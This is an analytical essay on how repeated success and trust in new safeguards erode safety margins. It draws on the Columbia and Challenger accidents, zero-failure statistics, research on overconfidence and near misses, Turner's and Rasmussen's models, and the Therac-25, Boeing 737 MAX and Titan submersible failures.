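The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August. NASA's specifications required that no debris hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights, much as they had treated the cracked turbine blades. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank had hit a booster. Managers cleared the next shuttle to fly before anyone had finished investigating, arguing that the risk was no greater than before.

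While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for military images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The engineers had to show that there was a danger before they could get the pictures that might have revealed one. They estimated the damage with a model tested on debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. The model predicted that the foam could have gone through the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage.

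The Board concluded that NASA had repeated the mistakes of Challenger. Vaughan helped with the Board's chapter comparing the two accidents, so its conclusion is not fully independent support for her theory. But the similarities in the flight records do not depend on her interpretation. In both cases, a type of damage that the design was meant to rule out happened anyway, and managers came to tolerate it because the shuttles kept returning safely.

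Her theory is much better at explaining how people came to tolerate a fault than at predicting which fault will cause a fatal accident. By 2003, more than 3,000 of the shuttle's most critical parts had waivers, and very few of those parts ever caused an accident. Grounding the fleet until all of them were fixed would have ended the programme, but NASA could have asked for pictures of Columbia's damaged wing.

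Even after the accident, the shuttle programme manager publicly doubted that such light foam could have destroyed Columbia. In July 2003 investigators fired a piece of foam at a panel from the front edge of a shuttle's wing, at about the speed of the original impact. The foam made a hole about 16 inches across.

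## Research on why success lowers people's guard

The space shuttle flew 24 times before the Challenger disaster without losing a crew, and NASA's managers treated that record as evidence that the shuttle was safe. It was weak evidence, as a short calculation shows.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose that every flight has the same chance p of ending in disaster, and that no flight affects the next. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A long run of successes is unlikely if p is large, so the run counts against large values of p. Statisticians usually reject any p that would have given the run less than a 5% chance. The largest p they cannot reject is

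p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 24 flights this comes to 11.7%. When n is above about 30, the simpler formula 3/n gives almost the same answer. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

| Successes without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
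|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

NASA managers estimated the risk of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 flights. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a disaster to support that estimate from experience alone.

The true risk may be far lower than the upper bound. But the 24 flights gave little reason to prefer management's figure to the 1 in 100 that working engineers gave Feynman. If the engineers were right, the shuttle had a 79% chance of completing all 24 safely. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely before the first flight should afterwards have given management's figure only a 56% probability.

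Some statisticians object to relying on the upper bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when people use it in further calculations, and recommends combining the clean record with everything else they know. For the shuttle, that would include the record of other solid-fuel rockets, which had failed about once in 25 flights. If an analyst gives that history the weight of 50 flights with two failures, adding the shuttle's 24 successes makes two failures in 74 flights, a risk of about 1 in 37. The answer depends on how relevant the analyst thinks the other rockets are, but this method makes that assumption explicit.

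*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises another objection, that the pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. If ten vital parts have each worked on all 24 flights, the upper bound on each part's chance of failure is 11.7%. Combining the ten bounds gives a 71% chance that at least one part fails on the next flight. Yet the whole vehicle has also flown 24 times without failing, so its bound is still 11.7%.

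A bigger problem is the assumption that the trials are independent and the system never changes. Only four of the shuttle's earlier launches took place at 63°F or below, so for launches that cold, n is 4 and the bound rises to 53%. No shuttle had launched anywhere near 31°F, the temperature at Challenger's last launch, so n for that launch was arguably zero and past successes could not rule out any failure rate. Successes also count for less when they share the same conditions. A bridge that stands through a hundred calm days has passed something closer to one test than to a hundred. Early X-ray operators could not even count a day as a success because they went home feeling well, since the harm could appear later.

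The assumption also fails when people respond to success by cutting the safety margin. In an invented example, a system starts with a failure risk of 1 in 1,000 per use, and its operators trim the margin after each success, raising the risk by 5% each time. By the 61st use, the risk is nearly 19 times what it was at the start, but there is a 70% chance that all 60 earlier uses went well. With the original margin, the chance would have been 94%. A clean record is likely either way, so it is weak evidence that the margin is intact.

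### Confidence and accuracy

People have to use their judgement when the record is too short to settle a question. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, point out that judgement is needed even when statistics are plentiful, because statistics can only partly determine a policy. The same three psychologists published experiments in 1977 on how often people are wrong when they feel sure.

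Researchers asked volunteers general-knowledge questions and had them rate how likely each answer was to be right. Answers the volunteers called absolutely certain were wrong about 20% of the time. In one version, people gave odds instead of percentages, and even when they put the odds at a million to one, they were right only about 90% of the time. They trusted their answers enough to bet money on them.

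The size of this effect depends a lot on the test. People are most overconfident on hard questions and tend to be underconfident on very easy ones. Some critics argue that the researchers' choice of questions produced much of the effect, because quiz writers like surprising facts. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* adds that the results vary with how researchers ask for confidence ratings, and that general-knowledge questions seem to produce unusually high overconfidence. It still concludes that overconfidence is common. Laboratory quizzes are weak evidence about engineers working in their own field.

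In a test reported in 1976, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to predict how high an embankment on soft clay could be built before the ground beneath it failed. Each engineer also gave a range that he thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it.

If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and independently, the chance that all seven would miss would have been 1 in 128. But they were predicting the same event from the same soil data, so one misleading feature of the site could have thrown off several predictions. Seven people and one embankment are also a very small sample. The result does not mean that the engineers' own embankments were close to failing, because engineers build them well below the predicted failure height. The danger comes when someone trusts the prediction enough to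 reduce that margin.

Geotechnical engineers seldom find out how good their predictions are. In *General Report of Technical Session 3B*, a conference review of monitoring studies, Van and Barends found that almost all the researchers had fitted their computer models after taking the measurements. Van and Barends were satisfied when these models came within 10 to 50% of the measurements, and predictions made in advance are unlikely to be more accurate.

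Physicists have made similar mistakes with error bars, the ranges they attach to their measurements. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) examined historical measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants, and found that the stated uncertainties were consistently too small. In 1941, the American physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The accepted value is about 299,792, so his error was four times his stated uncertainty.

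Error bars are good evidence because physicists published them before anyone knew the answer, so hindsight could not affect them. They also suggest how experts become overconfident. A physicist can measure the scatter in repeated readings, but a fault in the apparatus may shift every reading by the same amount. Taking more readings shrinks the scatter and the error bar but does not correct the fault. Castle Bravo's designers had the same problem with their predicted yield of 4 to 8 megatons.

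Wider error bars would miss fewer true values but would make measurements less useful. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, calls this a dilemma of safety versus precision. After many apparent discoveries failed to hold up, particle physicists adopted an unusually strict rule. They take a new effect seriously only if a result that extreme would be expected less than once in a million tries with no real effect.

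According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and American weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence, and all of them regularly learn how their judgements turned out. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance finds out the next day and can check hundreds of such forecasts within a year. An engineer who puts the chance of a collapse at 1 in 100,000 will never see enough collapses to check that estimate. Experience may therefore make an engineer much better at common tasks without improving their estimates of rare disasters.

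### Experiments on near misses

A near miss hurts no one but shows how a disaster might happen, so it could supply some of the missing feedback. People often take it as a success instead. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both well above the manager whose mission failed.

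Any organization that promotes people on such ratings will reward some of them for taking risks that happened to turn out well. Those managers also have no reason to change anything before the next mission.

In a second set of experiments, participants decided whether to take a risk with a rover on Mars. Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on how often the equipment failed, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. People in an ordinary workplace rarely know the true risk, so they have some reason to lower their estimate after a narrow escape, but these participants had the failure data. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near misses had made people feel safer without necessarily changing the probability they would have calculated.

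How people describe a near miss also seems to affect how cautious they are afterward. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, presented people with hazards such as an approaching hurricane and a storm threatening an oil rig. People who saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. After gas reached a secondary O-ring on flight 51-C, a manager could have used the same photographs to describe the flight either way.

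*Interpreting near misses*, an article from the American Industrial Hygiene Association, overstates the evidence when it calls the research "unequivocal" that near misses reassure people more often than they alarm them. Most of the experiments used an invented story or a single decision, and no participant risked losing a real spacecraft or a job. They show that a near miss can lower people's guard, but not by how much over years of work among colleagues who may see the same event differently.

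There is some evidence from NASA's records. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2013 study by Dillon, Tinsley and two others of the anomalies recorded on shuttle missions. Early missions produced many more reports than those shortly before the two disasters. The researchers thought that staff had come to see problems as normal and had stopped reporting them, rather than fixing them. But engineers fix faults as a programme matures, so fewer reports could also mean a better shuttle. O-ring damage and foam loss continued while managers worried less about them, which supports the researchers' explanation for those two faults but not necessarily for the rest.

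### Barry Turner's incubation period

In the 1970s, the British sociologist Barry Turner read official inquiry reports to find out what disasters had in common. In his account, an organization starts with beliefs about where the danger lies and takes precautions to match. During what he called the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but nobody notices or understands them. Eventually something happens that people cannot ignore, and often they don't change their beliefs until then.

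One of his cases was Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of waste from a coal mine slid onto a school in October 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. The heap stood on a spring and had slipped before. Three years earlier, the local council had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school.

Turner suggested several reasons why such signs go unnoticed. People may be busy with a more obvious problem. They may dismiss complaints from outsiders, who they assume don't understand the technical details. The relevant facts may be scattered among several organizations, so that nobody has enough of them to see the danger. The nuclear fuel plant in Novosibirsk, where uranium settled in two tanks that nobody monitored, fits this description closely.

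Sedlar and colleagues contrast Turner with Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents in very complex systems are probably unavoidable. Turner thought that warning signs nearly always precede disasters, often for a long time, and that people can prevent disasters by recognizing the signs and acting on them.

Inquiries are a poor test of this idea, because investigators who know the outcome can nearly always find a warning. As a better test, Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, suggests that investigators who find several near misses before a tank explosion ask whether that tank had more of them than tanks that did not explode.

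Suppose investigators find ignored warnings before 95% of disasters. If 10% of the sites that had no disaster also had ignored warnings, a site with a warning is about nine times as likely to have a disaster as the average site. If 90% of them did, it is only about 5% more likely, and a manager who acts on every warning will mostly be responding to false alarms. Turner's account would be wrong, or at least useless for prevention, if comparisons repeatedly found as many ignored warnings at the safe sites as at the others. It would also fail if most disasters had no incubation period. Castle Bravo arguably had none, since the error lay in the physics and no series of strange results had pointed to it, but it would take many such exceptions to refute a claim about what nearly always happens.

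### Jens Rasmussen's boundary

Turner explained why people fail to notice a growing danger, and Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer and safety researcher, tried to explain why it grows. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he describes everyday work as movement within three boundaries. If the work costs too much, the company fails. If it takes too much effort, the staff cannot keep up. If it becomes too careless, it crosses the limit of safe performance and there may be an accident.

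Managers push the work away from the boundary of economic failure by cutting costs, and workers push it away from the boundary of unacceptable workload by finding easier methods. Day-to-day conditions also vary, so people keep trying small changes, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Changes that save money or effort tend to stay. Since both pressures push the work away from these two boundaries, it is likely to drift towards the third, the limit of safety.

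People can see when they are over budget or exhausted, but often cannot see the limit of safety. A company finds out about a saving within months, whereas the added risk may take years to cause an accident. Backup systems can make the drift even harder to see. If a worker disables one of three barriers, nothing happens, because the other two still work. How much one person can safely neglect then depends on what people in other departments have already neglected, which that person cannot know.

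Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A shipyard had added heavy equipment to the ferry, trucks came aboard overweight, and it sometimes carried too many passengers. Its owners had moved it to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different way of docking, and were pressing for quick departures. Each of these decisions made sense to the people who made it, and few of them could have seen how it combined with the others.

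Rasmussen therefore thinks that finding the person who broke a rule explains little. Rules written for one task rarely allow for everything else a worker has to do at the same time, and civil servants can strike by following every rule to the letter. After any accident, an investigator can easily find someone who broke a rule, often by doing what everyone usually did. He adds that if this person had acted differently, some other small event would very likely have caused the accident later. Nobody can check this for a single accident, because it concerns what would have happened otherwise.

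He also doubts that bigger margins help for long, since people may use them up, and cites studies in which drivers compensated for anti-lock brakes. This objection applies only where people can use up the margin, as a driver with better brakes can by going faster. The railway could not take steel back out of the second Quebec Bridge. Safety campaigns counteract the loss of margin, he writes, but only for as long as someone keeps them going. He prefers to make the limit visible and let people practise working near it, and argues that operating close to a known limit may be safer than relying on a large margin that erodes unnoticed.

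The way to find the limit depends on how often things go wrong. Minor injuries on a building site are frequent enough that managers can count them to see whether safety is improving. Airlines and railways have fewer accidents and learn a great deal from each one. Nuclear plant operators cannot wait for meltdowns, so they have to rely on calculation. Rasmussen describes testing each of a plant's barriers separately as a partial way around the problem of short records.

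Supporting a claimed risk of 1 in a million by direct testing would take about 3 million trials without a failure. If a plant has three independent barriers that each fail at most once in 100 times, about 300 successful tests of each would be enough. Those tests are no longer enough if one event can disable all the barriers, as at Fukushima. Rasmussen proposes that staff monitor the assumptions behind a calculation while the plant is running.

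His evidence for the drift has the usual selection problem, because he relies on court reports from disasters at Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and the chemical plants at Bhopal in India and Flixborough in England. He says that competitive pressure to be cost-effective pushed all four towards an accident. Competition is also an odd explanation for Chernobyl, which belonged to the Soviet state, though the demand for electricity may have had a similar effect.

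A fair test of the model would follow many workplaces for several years, including those that never had an accident. Researchers would need to measure the pressure on each workplace and its distance from a limit fixed in advance, such as a stopping distance or the share of backup equipment in working order. The results would count strongly against the model if workplaces under heavy pressure moved towards the limit no more often than the others, or if those that moved closest to it had no more accidents. Researchers would also have to measure the safety campaigns and inspections that counter the pressure, because otherwise a supporter of the model could explain any accident by drift and any lack of accidents by a good safety campaign.

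### Reviews of high-risk industries

Sedlar and colleagues' review is broad but cannot provide this test. In February 2021 they searched four databases for papers on Vaughan's normalization of deviance and kept 33 of the 147 results, covering industries such as health care, oil and rail. They sorted the papers' content into seven themes, including production pressure, leadership and a lack of negative consequences, and proposed a model in which these themes reinforce one another.

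Searching for a theory by name mostly finds papers by people who already think it useful. Sedlar and colleagues also didn't search for Turner's theory or Rasmussen's, although they discuss both and consider Rasmussen's compatible with their own model. Most of the papers they reviewed were conceptual or reused existing material such as accident reports. One person coded all the text, and nobody has tested the model. Sedlar and colleagues acknowledge these last problems and call for experiments.

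The review's counts show how often papers discuss a factor, not how often it causes accidents. Of the 14 health-care papers, 11 mention production pressure and only three mention people becoming used to risk. Eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries mention people becoming used to risk. Doctors may become used to risk less often than refinery workers do, or people who write about hospitals may use other words for it.

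The review includes a 2005 paper by the political scientist Larry Heimann, which describes two opposite mistakes an organization can make, going ahead when it should have stopped and stopping when it could safely have gone ahead. Managers of a new and dangerous programme worry mainly about going ahead too soon. After some years without an accident, the delays and extra checks become the more visible mistake, so managers remove them until something fails and the cycle starts again. Sibly and Walker described a similar pattern with bridges.

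The review also includes a few studies of people at work, which come closer to direct evidence of drift. Researchers who observed and interviewed Australian train drivers found that the drivers had come to interpret signals in ways that let trains run faster. On some journeys, drivers routinely passed a series of cautionary signals without ever seeing a clear one, and they had largely stopped treating the cautionary signals as warnings. This is the kind of change Rasmussen's model predicts, and the researchers did not need a crash to detect it.

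In another study, experienced pilots said they had become used to flying in bad weather, and they took more risks than less experienced ones. The researchers interviewed only 28 people, and experienced pilots may also be better at flying in bad weather, so the interviews cannot show how much of the extra risk-taking came from skill and how much from having taken similar risks before without harm.

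## Trust in software and sensors: the Therac-25, the Boeing 737 MAX and the Titan submersible

A safety margin can shrink over years of small adjustments, but engineers can also remove a safeguard in a single decision because they trust a newer one to replace it. The old safeguard may be crude or expensive, and may not have visibly prevented anything in years. The new one is often a computer program or a set of sensors, which can do more but may fail in ways nobody has seen before.

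### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. It could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Producing X-rays required an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. The beam struck a target, and a filter then absorbed much of the resulting radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could reach the patient at close to full strength.

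An older model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, explain that AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One person had written the program over several years, partly from routines used in earlier models.

In its safety analysis of March 1983, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining errors out of the analysis. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either figure. AECL later told users that it had tested the software for 2,700 hours, by which it meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would, by the rule of three, exclude only failure rates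 above about 1 in 900 per hour.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six patients massive overdoses. A typical single treatment was about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation dose).

| Date and place | Estimated dose in rads | Harm to the patient | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the hospital that the suspected fault was not possible |
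| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | Blamed a faulty switch |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Lasting skin damage and minor disability | Said the machine could not have caused the injury |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical fault |
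| April 1986, Tyler | 4,000–25,000 in later tests | Brain damage; died after three weeks | Reproduced the fault with the hospital's help |
| January 1987, Yakima | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April, already terminally ill | Found a second software fault |

In the first Tyler accident, the operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. One part of the program set the beam's strength and another moved the turntable. The first part took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and a programming mistake kept it from registering most changes made during that time. The turntable therefore moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength.

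The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed a dose far below the one the operator had ordered, because the beam had overwhelmed the dose sensors. She pressed a key to proceed, and the machine fired again. Her video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she could not see or hear the patient trying to get up.

She had little reason to suspect an overdose. The machines often stopped for trivial reasons, as many as 40 times a day at another clinic, and she had learned in training that they had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

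AECL's engineers spent a day testing the Tyler machine and could not reproduce the message. After the second accident there, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until he could produce it at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type quickly. Because the fault depended on typing speed, an experienced operator could trigger it during ordinary work, while a slow, careful tester would never have found it.

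The second fault, at Yakima, involved a counter that could count only to 255. The program added one to it on each pass through a routine and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. On every 256th pass, the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The patient received the overdose because the operator gave a command at exactly that moment.

### Five orders of magnitude

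After the Hamilton accident, AECL decided that a small switch had probably indicated the wrong turntable position. It changed how the machine read the switches and told hospitals that this had improved safety "by at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. But AECL had never managed to make the switch fail, and it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm about the cause. Leveson and Turner suggest that AECL may have reached the figure by multiplying the failure probability of a switch by those of other safeguards, a calculation that would be of little use if the fault was in the software.

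The number also affected how doctors interpreted injuries. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn, the staff suspected the wires of her heating pad and X-rayed the pad to compare the patterns. They had asked AECL about the machine, and the company replied with two pages of technical reasons why it could not have caused the burn. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed there was an overdose because AECL had promised such a large improvement. They recorded the cause as unknown and recognized the burn as an overdose injury only a year later, after the second overdose there.

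The Therac-20 used some of the same software and had the fault that caused the Tyler accidents. The machine at the University of Chicago blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began to practise on it, sometimes three times a week. After hearing about the accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced these failures to the students' unusual ways of editing the treatment settings. The same software error occurred, but the Therac-20's hardware prevented the beam from coming on.

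This is unusually good evidence that the missing interlocks mattered, because two machines had the same software fault and the one with independent hardware protection injured nobody. It also shows how an old safeguard can make its replacement look safer than it is. Suppose a program makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 treatments, and an independent interlock fails to stop one such mistake in 1,000. Together they allow one accident in 10 million treatments. A manager who counts injuries will conclude that the program is extremely safe. Removing the interlock as redundant would then raise the risk a thousandfold, even though the program hasn't changed.

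Replacing hardware with software can still be reasonable, because switches wear out and a program can check more conditions than a simple circuit. But Leveson and Turner argue that hardware usually fails in fewer ways, so its failures are easier to guard against. The interlock also has to be independent of the program.

In September 1985, an independent consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable, and Canadian regulators asked for one that November. AECL did not agree to fit it until 1987, after the sixth overdose. By then the FDA wanted hardware that would stop the beam even if the program failed. One FDA official admitted that he could not be certain the agency had found every software error, but he was confident that the added safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. His assurance was more believable than AECL's because it didn't require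 the program to be perfect.

AECL's engineers probably believed that the Therac-25 could not give an overdose. They could not reproduce the fault, and the quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the machine shared routines with the Therac-20. The company's statements about earlier accidents are much harder to excuse. In March 1986 it told the Tyler hospital that it knew of no overdoses, although it had modified every machine after the Hamilton injury and a patient had sued it over an injury in Marietta. It had also written to American users about the Hamilton fault without mentioning that anyone was hurt.

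Each hospital thought it was dealing with a single unexplained injury. Poor record-keeping at AECL may be part of the reason, since FDA investigators found that the company had no system for following up suspected accidents. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information about AECL's practices survives.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

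Leveson wrote in a 2017 article, *The Therac-25*, that software often controlled the hardware backups engineers still used. The next year, a program crashed a Boeing 737 MAX by acting on a false reading from a single sensor.

The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that first flew in the 1960s. Its engines were larger and farther forward than those on earlier versions, which made the nose rise too easily at steep angles. Boeing added a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

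Boeing originally intended MCAS for extreme manoeuvres at high speed. It would act only if the plane was at a steep angle to the oncoming air and under an unusually high g-force, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights revealed a similar problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover that too. At low speed the g-force is normal and the tail has to move further to have the same effect, so Boeing removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act repeatedly. Each change made technical sense, but together they let MCAS move the stabilizer about four times as far, with one fewer check on when it acted.

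The MAX had two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the electric motor from driving the nose down. Boeing disabled this safeguard for MCAS because it would have prevented the system from working when a pilot was pulling the nose too high.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing told regulators the program's success on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence of its safety. That record was relevant only if the two versions were alike, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the tanker's version used more than one sensor and had less power to move the nose.

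Boeing thought one sensor was acceptable because it expected pilots to correct any mistake within about four seconds, even though their manuals did not describe the program. It therefore rated a false activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, two levels below "catastrophic". American rules forbid a design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, so the four-second estimate helped justify using one sensor.

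On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the plane hit the sea, killing 189 people. Another crew had faced the same fault the day before and survived by switching off the stabilizer's electric motor. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, reminded pilots of that procedure and let the planes keep flying while Boeing changed the software. In December an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people, for a total of 346 deaths in the two crashes. Its pilots had switched off the motor but could not move the stabilizer by hand at high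 speed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later found that Boeing had not properly considered how several alarms at once would affect pilots. Boeing's tests had simulated the stabilizer's movement but not the other warnings a faulty sensor would set off. This looks like a sincere misjudgement, because the engineers were following an accepted assumption about pilots, and a pilot who knew exactly what was wrong could stop the movement quickly. In 2015 a Boeing engineer had asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. He had thought of the fault, but that doesn't mean he or anyone else expected it to destroy an aircraft.

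Other evidence points towards concealment. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf knew about the test but did not tell the agency. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. Boeing had a strong reason to avoid extra training, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

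In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Later that year he discovered in a simulator that MCAS now operated at low speed, and wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. The word "unknowingly" suggests that his original statement was sincere, but he didn't correct it. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot in 2022, after his lawyers argued that engineers had kept him uninformed too.

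The FAA knew something about MCAS, but an international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that information about it had reached different groups in fragments, so none could easily see its full effect. Delegation made this worse because the people who knew most about MCAS worked for Boeing, which wanted it approved. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and act only once for each steep climb, and limited its power so that a pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

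### Titan and classification

OceanGate, an American company led by Stockton Rush, built the submersible Titan to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, 3,840 metres down. Its occupants sat inside a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends. Rush preferred carbon fibre because it was lighter than steel or titanium, so the vessel could carry more people and launch from a wider range of ships. On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded during a dive, killing Rush and the four others on board.

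Builders of deep submersibles usually submit them for classification, in which an outside society reviews the design, witnesses important tests and inspects the finished vessel. According to the NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), OceanGate planned to have Titan classified but dropped the plan in 2018. Rush thought classification would take too long and told someone in the industry that it was too expensive. In 2019 the company argued publicly that classification could not ensure safety, because annual inspections cannot check how a crew behaves on each dive.

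That is true, but it is a reason to add checks on the crew while keeping those on the hull. OceanGate could also point out that no recognized standard existed for carbon-fibre submersible hulls, though classification societies had a procedure for assessing new technology. The NTSB lists nine other crewed submersibles able to reach 4,000 metres, all operated under a classification society's review or a military standard.

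OceanGate's own tests gave it little reason to do without outside review. One analysis predicted that the first hull design would survive to about 13,200 metres, but a one-third scale model imploded at about 4,200. The company's analysis of the second design predicted about 7,500 metres, but the first model imploded at 2,800. OceanGate blamed wrinkles in the carbon fibre, changed the manufacturing process and built a new full-size hull. In 2021 it tested this hull to a simulated depth of 4,200 metres, only 9% deeper than the wreck of the Titanic. The test therefore demonstrated a factor of safety of only about 1.09 for a dive to the wreck, although the calculated factor was nearly 2.

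### Warnings and the monitoring system

In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, reported visible gaps between layers in material cut from the ends of the first hull. Rush acknowledged Lochridge's serious concerns about the vessel's safety in a conversation with him, and the company fired him a few days later. Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency but dropped the complaint after OceanGate sued him.

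That year, members of the Marine Technology Society's submarine committee drafted a letter that expressed "unanimous concern" about Titan and warned that the results could be catastrophic. Dozens of people in the industry signed it. The society never formally sent the letter, but one signatory said Rush had received a copy.

The first hull made cracking noises on several dives in 2019, and an employee then found a crack. The director of engineering refused to approve that summer's trips to the Titanic, and OceanGate dismissed him soon afterwards. But the company did cancel the trips, and it scrapped the hull after more tests. Rush was therefore willing to accept some evidence of danger, at least when the damage was plainly visible.

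OceanGate's main answer to doubts about the replacement hull was a monitoring system with eight acoustic sensors and sixteen strain gauges. The acoustic sensors detected the sound of fibres cracking under pressure. Thirty sounds above a set threshold during a dive triggered a yellow warning, and fifty triggered a red one, which meant the pilot should abort. The company expected a failing hull to become noisier gradually, so that it could retire the hull in time.

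A test in August 2020 gave the idea some support. OceanGate stopped it at 2,500 metres because the readings showed that a scale model was about to fail. But technicians can release the pressure in a test tank, whereas Titan needed about two and a half hours to return from the wreck. OceanGate had based the warning levels on the cracked first hull and on scale models, none of them made by the same process as the final hull. It also restarted the count on every dive, so the system could not warn of damage that built up over a season. According to the Jerusalem Post, the US Coast Guard found that Rush set all the warning thresholds himself and refused to allow an audible alarm.

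On 15 July 2022, as Titan surfaced from its 80th dive, people inside it and in a nearby boat heard a loud bang. Staff and passengers were told that the hull had shifted in its metal frame. The sensors had recorded a burst of noise and a sudden jump in strain. Rush looked at the data but told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens."

The strain gauges measured how much the hull deformed under pressure. In a sound hull, a graph of strain against depth is a straight line. The NTSB drew this graph and found straight lines up to and including dive 80. On each of the next three dives, the line from one of the gauges curved at depths of less than 500 metres, and other gauges showed changes too. The NTSB concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated at the time of the bang, and that OceanGate should have retired Titan immediately. OceanGate had plotted strain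 and depth side by side against time, which made the change harder to see.

The monitoring system had therefore recorded signs of the damage, but OceanGate failed to interpret them correctly. The company had a rule for how many cracking sounds should end a dive, but apparently no adequate rule for when a change in strain should retire the hull. After a bang, Rush had to decide whether the readings were bad enough to cancel the remaining dives. Cancelling would disappoint paying customers, which gave him an incentive to keep diving that a classification society would not have had.

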